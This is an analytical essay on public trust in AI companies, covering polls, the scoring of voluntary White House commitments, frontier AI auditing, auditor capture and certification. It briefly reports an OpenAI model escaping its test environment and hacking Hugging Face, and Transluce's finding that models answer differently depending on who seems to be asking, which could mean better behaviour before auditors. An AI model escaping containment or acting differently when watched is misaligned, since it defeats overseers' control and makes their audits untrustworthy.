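Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks later, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls represent the same public, at least 24% of Americans think the leaders' warnings are sincere but still distrust the leaders (50 + 74 − 100).

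A chief executive who warns of a disaster, truly expects it and keeps building is being honest, but hardly seems benevolent. The warning also suggests that the company is competent enough to build something very powerful but may be unable to control it. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), a survey of 1,087 adults who recorded spoken answers, a few people remarked without prompting that even AI's builders don't seem to feel in control. When the pollsters quoted Elon Musk's warnings and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk, a majority did not. Several mentioned the contradiction of warning about AI while building it.

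Some listeners discount the warnings because of who gives them, much as students in the Dutch experiments distrusted reasons that did not fit the speaker. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups on messages about AI risk. In July the message was that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei do. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced it with a story about an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

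The researchers were looking for messages that would win support for regulation, gave no figures for the effect, and changed other parts of the script between rounds. Still, people have good reason to find an accident more convincing than a chief executive's warning. A company is unlikely to stage a break-in at another firm to advertise its product. The break-in is also evidence about how well OpenAI controls its models, whereas people had to take the chief executives' warnings on trust.

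### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on whether they had kept their commitments.

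The research team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded with an excerpt from the original text. For example, the commitment on weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company got a point only if documents it had published itself by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator.

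| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (Another passage in the paper gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual company scores are consistent with 17%.) Only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats.

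A company that scored zero may have protected its weights without publishing how, since a detailed account could help thieves and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Secrecy probably doesn't explain every zero, though, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to meet two of the three indicators. Some of the companies hardly develop models, and Apple had only five months after signing, compared with about 15 or more for the others.

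Other scores were generous. The average for watermarks and similar labels was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images automatically got full marks. Wang and colleagues also credited companies for constructive steps even when their other conduct worked against the same goal. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

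### Unable or unwilling

A company keeps a promise only if it is both willing and able to. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a company is willing to do something hard and, independently, a 50% chance that it is able to. If it keeps a promise to do it, they learn that it was both. If it breaks the promise, the chance that it was unwilling rises to 67%, and so does the chance that it was unable. People will therefore attribute the broken promise to dishonesty or lack of skill depending on which they already suspected.

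Now suppose the promise is so easy that 95% of companies could keep it. If a company breaks it, there is about a 95% chance that the company was unwilling to keep it and about a 10% chance that it was unable to. Breaking an easy promise is therefore much better evidence about intent.

Protecting model weights from skilled thieves is hard, so a company that fails to do it may well be unable to. Offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws is much easier, and companies have no reason to keep such an offer secret. Yet eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average score was 34%. Some may have thought it hardly applied to their business, but a large developer with a low score more likely lacked interest than skill.

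A kept promise is good evidence of integrity only if the company might otherwise have acted differently. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, and doing so could hinder a release. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish what they changed because of it. A company can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it in time, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

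The newest pledges are more specific. On 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

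Companies of this size can easily hire an auditor, so one that misses the deadline will have trouble claiming it was unable to meet it. Meeting the deadline will prove little, because a careless company can hire an auditor too. The promise about the board is almost impossible to break, because a company only has to have aimed to hold the meeting.

### What an audit can verify

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a serious audit would involve. Independent experts would get secure access to a company's confidential information, check whether its claims about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, because a model can do harm without being sold.

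| What auditors examine | What they can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a model and its safeguards | Whether the safeguards worked in those tests | Whether they will work in other conditions |
| Computing records | Whether safety work got the resources the company promised | Whether it will keep getting them |
| Records of decisions, and interviews with staff | Who knew about a danger, and what they did | Why they did it |

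The first row is mainly about competence and the other two are mainly about conduct. None of them establishes a developer's motives. Suppose auditors find a flaw in two companies' models and both companies delay the release by a month, one because it cares about the people who might get hurt and the other because it is afraid of a bad report. Their records could be identical. Minutes of a private meeting might reveal the difference, but executives who know that auditors will read the minutes can choose their words.

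Records made before anyone expected an inquiry are more useful for this purpose. Germer (2026) discusses the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, and argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. These early records also help to distinguish a mistake from a choice.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, the proposal's near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more confidential information and depend less on the company's statements. Auditors can rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

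An audit today can give a fair amount of reassurance to people who think a developer is honest but error-prone. People who think the developer would deceive its auditors need reassurance more, but they have good reason to remain suspicious even after an audit.

Even competence is hard to audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it remains notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. In August the research group Transluce reported that AI models responded differently to the same task depending on the user's identity. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Models may therefore behave better with people they identify as auditors than with ordinary users.

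### Auditors who depend on the company

On 12 September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports two critics' reactions to auditors working inside AI companies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he worries that auditors who have a desk in the building and go to staff drinks will make friends with the people they should criticise. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls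 the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial.

Chiodo's two points are in tension, because auditors who talk to staff enough to understand the company may also come to like them. Rotating auditors might help, but each replacement would lack some of what the previous auditor had learned.

Auditors can also depend on a company for money, and one whose fee comes from the company has a reason to keep it happy. Even if every auditor is honest, the company can gain by choosing among them. Suppose it consults five good auditors, each with an independent 20% chance of overlooking a certain flaw, and publishes only the most favourable report. It has a 67% chance of getting at least one report that doesn't mention the flaw. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent this kind of shopping, disclosure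 of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between audit and industry jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies, and for a body that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are planning a body modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. It would have no government oversight and might start by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has also endorsed making outside reviews compulsory. Supporting such a law is a slightly stronger signal than hiring an auditor voluntarily,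 because a company can't drop a legal requirement when it becomes inconvenient. But the law would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so supporting it would carry little competitive risk.

### Certificates and the market for lemons

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes certificates that independent bodies would award based on an AI system's real-world results. Its economic argument comes from George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and so pay the same for both.

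As an invented example, suppose a careful developer's product costs 60 to make and is worth 100 to buyers, while a careless developer's costs 30 and is worth 50. Buyers who cannot tell them apart, and think each equally likely, will pay 75. At that price the careful developer earns 15 and the careless one 45, so being careful is less profitable. With a reliable certificate, the careful developer can charge 100 and earn 40, while the careless one can charge only 50 and earn 20.

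Papakonstantinou and colleagues doubt that publishing more information would be enough. A developer that documents its model's weaknesses gives competitors and potential litigants material to use against it, while a rival that discloses nothing avoids those risks. They also argue that unverified disclosures earn only limited trust. However, participants in the Singapore experiment rewarded openness when it was presented to them as a fact.

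A certificate of good results would mostly be evidence of competence, since a developer might earn one only because certified products sell for more. That would be fine for customers as long as the tests measured what mattered to them. But buyers' willingness to pay for safety may not protect people who are not customers, such as someone whose photograph a stranger alters with an AI tool. A certifier would have to deliberately include such harms in its assessment.

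### What specialists check and what the public notices

Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans support requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development, and 9% oppose it. Distrust of AI companies can't be the only reason for this support, because 24% of Americans have at least some trust in the companies' leaders. At least 10% of Americans must therefore both trust the leaders and want the standards. That is about two-fifths of those who trust the leaders, and the true share may be much higher.

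The question does not show whether supporters doubt the companies' competence or their intent, because independent standards would be a sensible response to either doubt. It also did not specify who would write the standards or pay for the checks. Some liberals in the Engagious groups feared that companies would flout the rules or that government would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

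People can want expert checks without following the results. Most of Slingshot's respondents could not tell AI companies apart well enough to say much about any of them. Those who had opinions talked about ethical conduct, privacy and putting profit first, and several praised Anthropic for its stand on military uses. Anthropic's document on the abilities and risks of Mythos is 244 pages long, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, so few people outside the field can have read it.

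The White House scores allow a rough comparison of specialists' findings with public opinion. The right-hand column gives net trust figures from Morning Consult's tracking of AI brands.

| Company | Indicators met by the end of 2024 | Net trust in its AI brand, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | +9 |
| Anthropic | 80% | +8 |
| Google | 77% | +23 |
| Microsoft | 73% | +21 |
| Meta | 67% | +8 |

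The two rankings are almost unrelated, though this could be chance, since they cover only five companies and were measured more than a year apart. The scores also depend on what each company chose to publish. Still, hardly anyone outside the field has seen the scores, so Google and Microsoft probably owe their lead to their older reputations.

If the public mostly notices accidents and scandals, a damning audit report will get much more attention than a clean one. A developer that cares about its reputation may then have a reason to prefer a lenient auditor, even if it is confident in its own work. Compulsory audits would weaken that incentive if someone other than the developer chose the auditor.
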